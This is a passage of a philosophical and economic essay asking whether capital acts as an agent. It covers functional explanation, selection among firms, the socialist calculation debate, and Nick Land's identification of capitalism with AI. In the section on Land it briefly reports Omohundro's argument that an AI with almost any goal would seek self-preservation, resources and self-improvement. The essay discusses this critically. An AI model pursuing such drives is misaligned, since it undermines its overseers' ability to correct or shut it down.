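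Elster came to think this argument hard to fault in principle, but he doubted that Marxists could use it. Capitalism seems to have arisen only once, which is too few cases to establish a law about when it arises. Two things may also occur together regularly because they share a cause. Elster adapts an example from the historian Paul Veyne, in which the subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their lot where inequality was severe, which was also where their resignation was most useful to the rulers. A consequence law would therefore hold, since resignation appeared wherever it would be useful. But severe inequality caused both the resignation and its usefulness, so the usefulness did not explain the resignation.

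A consequence law for the Factory Acts would be that states limit working hours when, and only when, overwork is using up their workers. Marx's evidence from abroad does little to support it. He says France got its twelve-hour law from the revolution of February 1848, which suggests the timing depended more on politics than on the condition of the workforce.

Allen Wood, another philosopher who wrote on Marx, argued in the journal *Inquiry* in 1986 that Elster demanded too much of functional explanations. He accepted that Marx's own functional explanations were defective, but he thought Elster's objections in principle attacked a caricature. Nielsen similarly holds that a reconstructed form of functional explanation can survive Elster's critique. Cohen seems to have been less sure by then. Alan Ryan, in *Can Marxism be rescued?* (London Review of Books), reports that Cohen had come to agree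 with Elster that such explanations are indefensible, though the wording is Ryan's.

Wood and Cohen are right that a mechanism isn't always necessary. Doctors had good evidence that smoking causes cancer before they understood how, because they had compared thousands of smokers with people who didn't smoke. Someone who says that capital wanted the Factory Acts has neither a mechanism nor a comparison of that kind.

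### Selection among firms

Cohen's ten communities also suggest how a mechanism might work. The benefit of religion partly explains why every surviving community has one, since the communities without one died out. This is so even though the surviving community's need for a religion did not cause it to adopt one.

The American economist Armen Alchian applied this reasoning to firms in 1950. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where the remaining travelers will be without knowing why they chose it. Firms too may choose their methods by habit or guesswork, and the ones that cover their costs survive. Like Best's "baseline of viability," Alchian's condition for survival is making some profit, not the greatest possible profit.

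People still make all the choices in this process. As the sociologist Erik Olin Wright explains in his replies to Williams and the other students, market selection works through what managers and customers do, but a feature of a firm can survive because it is profitable even if nobody chose it for that reason. In one of Cohen's examples, managers enlarge their factories for prestige, and the larger factories survive because they happen to be cheaper to run.

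Sidney Winter pointed out in the 1960s that Alchian's argument needs two more assumptions. A firm that succeeds must keep the habits that made it succeed, and its success must make it grow. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson called these habits routines, a firm's regular ways of setting prices, hiring and investing. In their model, firms keep a routine while it is profitable enough and look for another when profits fall.

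Suppose two groups of firms begin with £1 million of capital each. One group reinvests enough to grow by 5 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. After *t* years the first group's share of the total is

1.05^t / (1.05^t + 1.03^t).

After a hundred years the first group has about £131.5 million and the second about £19.2 million, so the first holds 87 percent. The average growth rate of all the capital has risen from 4 percent to about 4.7 percent, although no firm has changed its routine. Someone who saw only the totals might think capital had become greedier.

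This meets Elster's conditions. A high rate of reinvestment enlarges the firms that practice it, and their size makes the practice more common across the economy. The owners need not intend or notice this effect. Elster accepted explanations of this kind in his 1982 article. In a passage that Williams quotes, he says there "can be no objection" to explaining market behavior by natural selection among competing firms.

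The example also shows that a less profitable group can grow faster. Suppose the first group earns 6 percent and its owners spend 1, leaving 5 to reinvest, while the second earns 10 percent and its owners spend 7, leaving 3. The first group still ends up with 87 percent of the capital.

Selection of this kind is slow, too. After ten years the first group holds only 55 percent. If heirs took over every 25 years and the two groups swapped habits each time, each would hold exactly half after a century. By 1986 this had become Elster's main doubt. He argued that the conditions firms face usually change too fast for selection to catch up. He added that a process without intentions can only follow a moving target, not aim ahead of it as a hunter does. A firm that takes losses for five years to prepare for a future market needs somebody who expects that market to come.

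### What selection favors

Economists have since worked out more exactly which investors end up with a market's wealth. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) began with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a payment if next year's cotton crop fails. Investors who disagree about the crop are in effect betting against each other, and those with less accurate beliefs tend to lose. Patient investors also gain on impatient ones because they consume less of their wealth.

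Blume and Easley's simplest case combines accuracy and patience in a single score. It assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds and that each year's chances are the same. An investor's score is

ln β − I,

where β is the weight she gives to consumption next year relative to this year, and *I* measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. If the crop fails with probability *p* and she believes the probability is *q*, then

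I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the long run, the investor with the highest score ends up with almost everything.

Suppose the crop fails in half of all years. Anna knows this, and her β is 0.97, so *I* is zero and her score is about −0.030. Ben is more patient, with a β of 0.98, but he thinks the crop fails 60 percent of the time. This error lowers his score by 0.020, to −0.041, so Anna ends up with the wealth. If he thought it failed 55 percent of the time, the error would lower his score by only 0.005, to −0.025, and he would displace Anna even though her estimate is the correct one.

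Markets are not complete in this sense, because nobody sells claims on most of the things that can happen to a business. A person with mistaken beliefs may therefore never have to bet on them against someone better informed. Blume and Easley construct cases in which an investor who overestimates his returns saves more as a result and drives out one who judges them correctly. In a separate paper on firms (2002), they find that selection favors profit maximizers when firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, but may not once firms can attract outside investment, as most large firms do.

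### Putting "capital wants" into other words

"Capital wants to grow" is fairly defensible if it means that firms which reinvest more come to hold a larger share of all capital, and that firms which can't cover their costs close. It then describes a population of firms, and can be true even if many owners would rather do something other than grow their business. It depends on firms keeping their habits and on taxes, wars and inheritance not breaking up the larger fortunes. Growth plays a role similar to that of the score in training an AI system, although nobody chose growth for that role.

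"Capital wants long hours" can be translated in a similar way wherever longer hours reduce a firm's costs. "Capital wanted the Factory Acts" is harder to defend, because under the same pressure a mill that adds an hour expands, while one that keeps hours shorter loses business before its spinners' better health can make up for it. Marx's better-supported account credits the Acts to workers and their allies, against the resistance of many mill owners. If capital had brought them about, the Acts could have been good evidence for the agent reading, since we would expect an agent with foresight to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

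The claim that "capital wants to replace workers with machines" is only partly right. Some Marxists explain labor-saving inventions by saying that they reduce the demand for labor and so hold wages down, which benefits capital. Elster answers that capital has no "eyes that see and hands that move." When wages rise, a single firm has a reason to use more of the machinery it already knows about. But the economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out that the firm has no special reason to look for inventions that save labor, since it gains as much from saving a pound on coal as a pound on wages. The economic historian Paul David suggested that expensive labor pushes firms toward mechanized methods, and that if those methods improve faster than others, later techniques will use still less labor. If David is right, the claim correctly describes the direction in which firms learn, even if no one is trying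 to lower wages for the benefit of capitalists as a class.

"Capital wants docile schoolchildren" is the weakest explanation, because a school doesn't usually close when its former pupils make poor employees. To defend it, someone would have to name the employers who pressed for a certain kind of school and show that officials listened.

In the bread example, if the supermarkets paid for the new council's election campaign, "capital wanted the price control gone" means that the supermarkets wanted it gone and spent money to remove it. If they did nothing, the claim needs evidence from other towns. Supermarkets might open stores only where bread prices are uncontrolled, so towns that kept the control might lose jobs, and their councils might then lose elections. In that case, price controls would tend to disappear where they cut into profits, even if no supermarket had asked a council to repeal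 one.

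## Markets as distributed computers in the socialist calculation debate

A government that owned every bakery, mill and mine would have to set millions of prices, and in 1920 economists began to argue about whether it could do so sensibly. During this argument, called the socialist calculation debate, people on both sides came to describe the market as a machine for handling information. If they were right, the market does some of what a mind does, which may seem to favor the reading of capital as an agent.

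### A dam or a coal mine

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that a socialist state could have money and that its citizens could trade consumer goods. If they exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, officials handing out tobacco would have to respect that rate. But he argued that the state would own all the machines, ore and power stations, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

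One of his examples is the choice between damming a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Suppose the dam takes 5,000 tons of cement and 200 workers for a year, and the mine takes 1,000 tons of steel and 400 workers. If cement costs £2 a ton, steel £12 and a year's work £60, the dam costs £22,000 and the mine £36,000. If cement is scarce enough to cost £5 a ton, the dam costs £37,000 and the mine is cheaper. Without prices, an engineer can list these quantities but can't add them up, so he can rank the two methods only if one uses less of everything.

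Mises admitted that money prices leave things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil, but he thought people could weigh those things directly. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates his problem as the yes-or-no question of whether any allocation of goods in an economy achieves a given policy objective. That makes it look like a problem for a computer, which is how the Polish economist Oskar Lange eventually saw it.

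### Prices by trial and error

Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a price doesn't have to come from a market, because it only has to reflect how scarce one thing is compared with others. The introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay describes Lange's scheme, in which shoppers buy what they like and a Central Planning Board sets the prices of machines and materials. Managers must keep costs as low as they can and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The Board raises a price when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus. Lange proposed a statue of Mises for the planners' great hall, in thanks for making socialists face the problem.

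An example with two goods shows how the rule works. A farmer has 20 sacks of wheat and a weaver has 10 pieces of cloth, and each wants to spend half his income on each good. The board fixes wheat at 1 shilling a sack and first tries 1 shilling for cloth. The farmer, with 20 shillings, wants 10 pieces of cloth, and the weaver, with 10 shillings, wants to keep 5. Together they want 15 pieces, but there are only 10.

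The board adds a tenth of a shilling for each missing piece, raising the price to 1.5 shillings. Together they now want about 11.7 pieces, so the board raises the price to about 1.67, at which they want 11. The corrections shrink as the price approaches 2 shillings, where each wants 5 pieces. The wheat market balances at that price too, since each ends up with 10 sacks. If the board instead added a whole shilling for each missing piece, the price would jump from 1 to 6, drop to 2.67 and then to 1.42, and keep overshooting.

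Two goods have only one relative price, which can only rise or fall, so small enough corrections lead to a balance. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf showed that with three goods the corrections can fail to reach one. In a version of his example, a baker has 12 portions of bread, a dairyman has 12 of butter and a jam maker has 12 of jam. Each wants two goods in equal amounts: the baker wants bread and butter, the dairyman butter and jam, and the jam maker jam and bread. If all three prices are equal, each sells half of what he has and every market clears.

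Suppose instead that bread starts at 2 shillings and the others at 1. The baker can afford 8 portions each of bread and butter, the dairyman 6 each of butter and jam, and the jam maker 4 each of jam and bread. In total they want 12 portions of bread, 14 of butter and 10 of jam. The board therefore raises the price of butter, lowers that of jam, and leaves that of bread unchanged, although bread is the overpriced good. If it keeps adjusting prices smoothly, in proportion to each shortage or surplus, butter will eventually cost 2 shillings and the others 1. Later jam will be the most expensive, and then bread again. The prices circle forever around the equal prices that would have satisfied everyone.

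Scarf's example shows that Lange had no general guarantee that his method would work, and that anyone who expects supply and demand always to bring prices into balance has no such guarantee either. It doesn't show that actual prices go in circles, because it assumes, like the other example, that nobody trades until the board has finished, and no real market works that way.

### The price of tin

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, thought that Lange's board would lack the information it needed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed to people's knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will come up for sale. A planner who relies on statistics loses such facts, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.

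Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and people who use tin economize on it without knowing which has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so people who have never bought tin economize on the substitutes. Hayek considered it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a kind of machinery for registering change, or a system of telecommunications, though he did not think the adjustments were perfect.

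Marx's bootmaker learned through this system that he had worked too slowly. Marx stressed that the bootmaker had to submit to the price, while Hayek stressed that people can respond to a price without knowing its cause. These descriptions are compatible, and both fit the system reading, since Hayek marvels that tens of thousands of people use less tin "without an order being issued."

But one center can sometimes make the decisions even when knowledge is scattered. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction, in which only the bidders know what the item is worth to them, but a single auctioneer collects the bids and determines the winner. Hayek's argument therefore also depends on his claim that most economic knowledge can't reach the center in a usable form. He could have added that people have reasons to send false reports. For example,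 a factory manager who expects a quota will understate what his factory can make.

### How hard the sums are

In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek had become much simpler. Planners could solve the equations for prices on an electronic computer in less than a second. He described the market as an old computing device, slow and prone to oscillate, that worked through a social process instead of a physical one. He granted that some economies might be too complex for any computer and would still need the market.

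Computer scientists have since studied how quickly the work grows as goods and people are added. In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that prices which clear every market exist under certain assumptions, but their proof gives no quick way to find them. Finding them is like searching a building in which no room has more than two doors. Someone who starts in a room with one door and never turns back must end in another room with one door, so he knows that room exists, but he may have to walk through an astronomical number of rooms to reach it.

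Problems of this form belong to a class called PPAD, and a problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most experts believe PPAD-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it. In 2006 Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed that finding equilibrium prices for traders who want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's do, is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a two-player game. That year Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that the game problem is PPAD-hard.

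These results concern the worst cases, and real economies may be easier. If everyone divided their income in fixed shares, as the farmer and the weaver do, a computer could quickly find the prices of a great many goods. The results also do not favor markets over planners. If no method can find the equilibrium quickly, there is little reason to think that buyers and sellers find it by haggling, though an economy can still feed people at prices that are somewhat wrong.

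Planning also poses a computing problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, Farrell's co-author on language models, estimated its size in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He considered linear programming, a method the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered for getting the most valuable output from limited resources. Under the best guarantees Shalizi knew of, the number of steps needed to find a solution grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide.

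The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planners must set quantities for each place. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the computation takes about 30 billion times as long (1,000^3.5), or roughly a thousand years.

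The answer depends heavily on the exponent. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method in which the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^2.37. If it too could solve the smaller problem in a second, the larger one would take about five months. Nobody has made that method practical, and a plan that also distinguished dates and qualities would need far more than 12 billion quantities. Shalizi considers the obstacle a matter of scale, not principle.

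He found no shortcut through prices either, since computing the best prices is, as far as anyone knows, as hard as computing the best plan. Planners could split the problem among many computers that work mostly independently, but Shalizi observes that each would then be very much like a firm. He also cites Rob Axtell's finding that pairs of traders can reach an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only as *n*². This supports the idea of the market as a distributed computer, but the market could reach different equilibria for the same problem, depending on who happens to trade with whom first.

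Some of Shalizi's readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown planning to be feasible. Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell rely on most goods having few direct inputs. If 12 million goods need a hundred inputs each, one pass through the list takes 1.2 billion multiplications. Perhaps twenty passes give a good approximation of everything the economy must produce, and an ordinary computer can do this in minutes.

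In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi answered that this method adds up the inputs for a plan somebody has already chosen. It assumes the planners know how much of each good they want and have picked one way of making it. For Mises's river and coal mine, it would give the total cement and steel each project needs but wouldn't show which to build.

Cockshott and Cottrell have an answer to part of this. They would count costs in hours of labor and have planners make more of any good that shoppers will pay more for than it costs. Planners could then choose the production method that takes fewer total hours. But Mises had objected in 1920 that labor time doesn't measure the scarcity of materials. A river that can drive only one power station takes no labor to produce, yet using it for one project rules out another.

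### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The American economist Don Lavoie argued in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985) that faster computers would not answer the Austrian objection. He drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. A baker, for example, may judge by touch when dough is ready but be unable to give a rule for it. Lavoie also held that rivalry creates new knowledge. If his neighbor had not cut the price, the mill owner in the earlier example might never have found out how cheaply he could weave, and he would have had no figure to send to a planner.

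The half-empty steamer is an easier case, because a shipper who knows about it can report it and a booking system can now record it. AI may make it possible to record some of what the baker knows too. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI systems extract know-how from recordings of skilled people at work and can process more information at once than any head office could. They expect both changes to centralize decisions. They cite the early case of Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

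Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the shops with managers who each own one. Central ownership strengthens headquarters' incentive to invest but weakens the managers', since a manager who owns nothing has less to fall back on. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value she could get alone. If headquarters can use what the managers know but can process only *K* of *N* similar shops, central ownership is more efficient whenever

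λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and α at 0.2, a λ of 2.5 is enough to make central ownership more efficient if headquarters can handle half the shops, and a λ of 1.25 is enough if it can handle them all. Central ownership may still be more efficient when λ is lower, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If managers can't pass on their knowledge at all, it is more efficient in the model for them to own the shops, as Hayek would expect.

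Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move know-how from headquarters to local owners. A café franchise keeps much of its skill in marketing and supply at headquarters, and a café owner with a capable AI system might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that conclusions about Hayek and socialism follow from a model of firms.

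Mises gave a good reason for that doubt when he noted that state-owned enterprises in capitalist countries could calculate because private firms around them still set prices. A retail chain is in the same position. Its headquarters knows what a truck costs because other companies bid for trucks, so even a very well-informed headquarters does not show that planners could do without such bidding. In a 2023 column in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that a language model could capture Hayek's dispersed knowledge, but noted that the companies building such models centralize information anyway.

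Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with a market of 140 firms in simulated economies with 150 sectors. On a scale that combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, the planner's average loss was 0.10 in the main runs and the market's was 0.31. But in a typical run, about 41 percent of the sectors had no firm to supply them. The planner could also use a table showing which goods are used to make which others, while the firms could not, and the program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result tests the software and does not establish that planning works better.

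### What a market maximizes

Whoever computes a plan must also decide what the plan is for. In his notes *Planned Economies* (2021, updated 2025), Shalizi calls this the second great obstacle to planning, alongside scale. A firm can compare towels with diapers by their profit, but planners for a whole country must decide how many towels a diaper is worth, and citizens will disagree.

A market settles such questions without anyone deciding them, and economists can calculate what the outcome implies. Suppose two people have £90 and £10 to spend on a town's 100 loaves and 100 pints of milk, and each spends half their money on bread and half on milk. The richer person gets 90 loaves and 90 pints, and the poorer person gets 10 of each. Assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of what they consume, so that an extra loaf matters less the more they have. A planner who wanted the greatest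 total welfare would give each person 50 loaves and 50 pints.

To reproduce the market's result, the planner has to count the richer person's welfare nine times. If *x* is her number of loaves, he maximizes

9 ln x + ln(100 − x),

which is greatest when 9/x = 1/(100 − x), so *x* is 90. The milk works out the same way. At that point one more loaf would do the poorer person nine times as much good as the richer one, and the weights exactly cancel the difference. The result holds for any number of people with logarithmic welfare in a competitive market: the equilibrium maximizes the sum of their welfare, each weighted by wealth. Shalizi makes the same complaint in plainer terms, that a market registers people's needs only up to the limit of their money.

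Marx attributed a different goal to capital, that of turning £100 into £110, and nothing in the weighted sum rewards this. The sum contains bread and milk, and once they have changed hands, nobody has a reason to trade further, as with Marx's peasant who sells corn to buy clothes. It also takes each person's wealth as given, whereas accumulation changes wealth and therefore whose wants count next year. Evidence that the market computes prices is therefore not evidence that capital pursues growth, or the reverse, because these are two processes.

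Shalizi doubts that a whole economy could have profit as its goal, because profits are claims on goods that other people produce, and it makes no sense for an economy to maximize its claims on itself. Marx would answer that surplus value is work and not just a claim, so the total can grow. But even then somebody would have to show that the total guides anything, because each owner looks at his own profit.

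The wealth-weighted sum doesn't guide anyone either. The two shoppers need not know it exists, and an economist can find some weighted sum that fits almost any efficient equilibrium after the fact. A hanging chain likewise takes the shape that minimizes its energy without aiming to. In the 1890s the American economist Irving Fisher built a tank of floating cisterns joined by levers. The water settled at levels that represented equilibrium prices. The tank computed what Lange wanted his board to compute, though the water was not an agent.

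When one way to its goal is blocked, an agent looks for another, as the guard dog does. If a council fixes the price of bread, the price stops adjusting, as the water in Fisher's tank would if someone jammed a lever. Bakers may sell loaves at the back door for more than the legal price, but they do it for the money, and we can explain the trade completely by describing the bakers and their customers.

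Shalizi still thinks Marx was right about how this feels. He writes that each of us confronts the market as "an autonomous and deeply alien force." He thinks it has ends only to a "limited and debatable extent." But he adds that people can confront a bureaucracy, or their own democracy, in the same way. A planning board could therefore be as alien to the baker as the price of bread, even if it solved all its equations.

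## Nick Land's claim that capitalism is artificial intelligence

Shalizi thinks the market has ends only to a limited extent, but the British philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism has a single end, which it shares with artificial intelligence. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he told a conference that this had been the only question guiding his work for twenty years. "Teleological" means concerning ends or purposes. Land thinks the growth of capital and the growth of machine intelligence are one process with one destination, which is the most literal version of the agent reading.

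Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998. Rios (2025) reports in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* that he now says his texts from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s belong to "another life." But he kept their main claim. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of his philosophy, finds no fundamental break between his early and late views of capital.

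Land has recently become much better known. According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen has called him a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, and a guest on Tucker Carlson's podcast spent much of an October 2025 interview discussing him. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes Andreessen's wish that "the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever." Land says that Silicon Valley influenced him, rather than the reverse. He also helped found neoreaction, a far-right movement opposed to equality, and defends what he calls "race realism." His following and his politics are not evidence for or against the claim that capitalism is artificial intelligence.

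### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari described desire as a productive activity that runs through bodies, tools and institutions, with no person at its center. They called the things it connects "machines." People usually think of desire as a person's wish for something he lacks, but this account lets Land write about desire in an economy without saying whose desire it is.

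He also adopted their term deterritorialization, which means the loosening of people and things from the places and rules that held them. One example is a farm laborer who leaves his village to work in a mill. If he later settles in a company town and becomes an ardent nationalist, he has been reterritorialized. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism does both. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further with it and "accelerate the process." Their question inspired accelerationism, which Mackay and Avanessian define in *#ACCELERATE#* as the view that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting tendencies.

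Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), restates this in terms of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. A thermostat uses negative feedback to reverse changes in temperature. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker creates positive feedback, in which each sound makes the next one louder. Land equates deterritorialization with positive feedback and says accelerationists have never really talked about anything else.

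In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari had denied that capital's system of rules was a machine of this kind, "not even an automatic or cybernetic machine." In "Circuitries" (1992), reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, Land dismisses their denial as preposterous humanism. He argues briefly that social rules that make things run automatically are already part of cybernetics. But clerks have to apply the rules of accounting and courts have to enforce contracts, so Land would have to show that these rules run without them. The identification of capital with AI is therefore his own, and he cannot cite *Anti-Oedipus* as authority for it.

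### From saving to intelligence

Land never sets out his argument step by step, but it can be pieced together from his texts. His essay "Teleoplexy" (2014), in Mackay and Avanessian's collection, begins with saving. A farmer who eats less this year can buy a plow, harvest more next year, and buy another plow. Land holds that commerce and industry stimulate each other in the same way, so capital grows by positive feedback.

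He then argues that means turn into ends. The farmer bought the plow to get bread, but a firm that spends its earnings on more equipment, so that it can earn more and buy more equipment, has made equipment the purpose as well as the means. Critics have long complained that modern economies reverse means and ends in this way. Land accepts their description but doesn't share their regret. He writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

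Firms' products keep changing, from cotton to cars to software, but the ability to solve problems helps in making any of them. In recent interviews, according to The New World, Land supports this by citing the "basic drives" described by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own thinking. If capital is like that, the growth of problem-solving ability is the one aim it can keep while everything else changes. Problem-solving ability is intelligence, and machines supply more and more of it, so Land concludes that capital and AI are converging. He coined the word "teleoplexy" for a purpose that emerges in this way and reinforces itself. He thinks prices would eventually direct money into machines that copy and improve themselves.

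The first step is sound, and Marx had described the same circuit as M–C–M′. The second step is weaker. A forest fire also grows by its own output, since burning trees heat their neighbors, but it does not burn in order to burn. Land gives "teleoplexy" several meanings, and the easiest to satisfy is teleonomy, the biologists' term for behavior that looks purposeful without any intention. A guard dog that tries the back gate after seeing a stranger try it would qualify. Positive feedback is not enough even for teleonomy, because a fire would not qualify.

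The third step wrongly equates profit with problem-solving. Firms survive by covering their costs, and a cleverer method may cost more. In Britain in the 2000s, many garages gave up their automatic car washes while hand car washes spread, because cheap labor made washing by hand more profitable.

Land's conference remarks base the final step on a resemblance. People who study intelligent machines and people who defend free markets both keep returning to self-organization, in which order arises without anyone planning it. He mentions the biologist Stuart Kauffman's randomly wired circuits and groups of simple robots that behave in complex ways. But if self-organization made capitalism identical with AI, it would also make capitalism identical with Kauffman's circuits. AI has also had funders who were not seeking profit, such as the US Defense Department, which paid for much of the early research.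 "Teleoplexy" treats states, companies and research institutions as partly "masks" behind which the process advances, which gives Land a reply, but that reply assumes the single process he is trying to prove.

### Whether growth speeds itself up

Land writes that accelerationism has to track what happens, "whether to confirm or disconfirm" its expectation of runaway growth in machine intelligence. Part of his thesis can be tested, because he expects growth to get faster, which positive feedback alone does not guarantee. Suppose an economy's capital is 100 and grows at first by 2 percent a year. The time it takes to double depends on whether that rate rises, falls or stays the same as capital grows.

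| Growth rate as capital grows | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 percent | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| Rises in proportion to capital | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years |
| Falls in inverse proportion to the square root of capital | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |

Every row has positive feedback, because more capital always brings a larger yearly increase. But growth explodes only in the second row, where capital becomes infinite after 50 years. No real economy could do that, but statisticians could see the growth rate rising long before the trend had to end.

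In "Meltdown" (1994), as Tuomas recounts, Land listed years that get closer together as they approach the present, beginning with 1500, 1756 and 1884 and ending with 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps halve, from 256 and 128 years at the start to two years and one at the end. If they keep halving, they run out in 2012, the year that the editors of *Fanged Noumena* give for the culmination. No such culmination happened in 2012. The failure of this specific prediction doesn't refute the idea that growth is accelerating.

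His later texts are harder to test. "Teleoplexy" allows that states or companies might divert the process or even abort it, perhaps for the sake of a "friendly AI." When Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed in 2013 to separate technological acceleration from capitalism, Land replied that anything able to sustain acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital." If every slowdown counts as interference and every source of rapid growth counts as capital, no observation could contradict his claim. His definition also settles, without evidence, the reasonable question of whether a publicly owned laboratory could advance AI as fast as a private one.

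### An invasion from the future

In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land wrote that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. The New World interprets this as a claim that causes can run backwards, with a future AI acting on the past to bring itself about. The essay does say that AI is "already lurking, in the future," and that people are being drawn toward it.

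In the more sober version in "Teleoplexy", values that don't exist yet influence what people produce today, because the price of a factory or a share depends on what buyers expect it to earn. But if a company spends £10 million on a factory in 2026 because it expects to sell chips in 2031, the forecast it made in 2026 explains the spending, and the sales of 2031 add nothing to the explanation. In the 1840s, investors paid for British railways whose expected profits never came, so those profits can't have caused the construction.

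Firms with profitable habits outgrow the rest, and a similar kind of selection explains other facts that might impress Land's readers. People who played video games spent years paying for faster graphics chips, which later proved very good at training neural networks. Researchers tried many methods and kept the ones that worked on chips they could buy, so AI came to fit the chips, even though it can look as if AI had arranged for its own hardware.

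Looking back from a success also makes it easy to overlook lines of development that stopped. Airliners became faster for half a century, up to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Someone writing then could have described the history of aviation as drawn toward supersonic travel. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and passengers have flown more slowly since.

Land cites the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's proposal that clay crystals were copying themselves before life began, and that DNA formed with their help and then replaced them. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines might now be replacing people in a similar way. This is a serious possibility, and perhaps the best version of Land's idea, because it explains how something could displace its makers without their intending it. But in Cairns-Smith's account the replacement happens through ordinary variation and selection, one generation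 after another, so this example doesn't involve any influence from the future either.

### A model that begins with an agent

In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) draw on Land, Marx and several schools of economics to formalize the idea mathematically. They define capital as "a historical agential system" made up of quantified value and whatever seeks to maximize it. Their first proposition, that capital is a historical agential system, repeats part of this definition.

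The notation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. At each step, an agent receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a*, and a function *r* gives the reward as a number. The agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment is another rule, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation. For a mill owner, the observation might be the price of cloth and the action might be buying a loom.

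In the model, capital consists of small equal units, like pennies, and each unit makes certain observations and actions available to whoever controls it. Accumulated capital is the sum of all rewards so far:

G_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t.

Carissimo and Korecki divide the units among agents, which may be people, companies, nations or AI systems. They state that each agent's goal is to increase the capital in its own share. Counting time from the present, it maximizes

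R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …,

where *R* is the reward to its whole share at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. If γ is 0.9, £120 next year counts as £108, so the agent will give up £100 today to get it. If γ is 0.8, the £120 counts as only £96, and the agent takes the £100.

Carissimo and Korecki therefore build agency into their definition and state the goal of accumulation as a proposition about each agent. They derive neither from evidence about firms or markets. Their notation can't establish either one, because it fits almost anything that responds to its surroundings. For example, a thermostat detects the temperature and turns the heating on or off, and we can easily write down a reward that it maximizes. Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that their definition is self-referential, and they leave for later work the task of testing the model against economic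 crises and transfers of wealth.

Even if every agent in the model seeks accumulation, capital as a whole need not. The two mills in the earlier example together made £100 a week with the old looms, £150 when only the first had new ones, and £100 again when both did. A single agent controlling both mills and maximizing total profit would have stopped at £150, but two agents each seeking their own profit went on to £100. In the model, capital is one agent with one goal only if a single agent controls all of it. With many agents, the model fits the system reading better.

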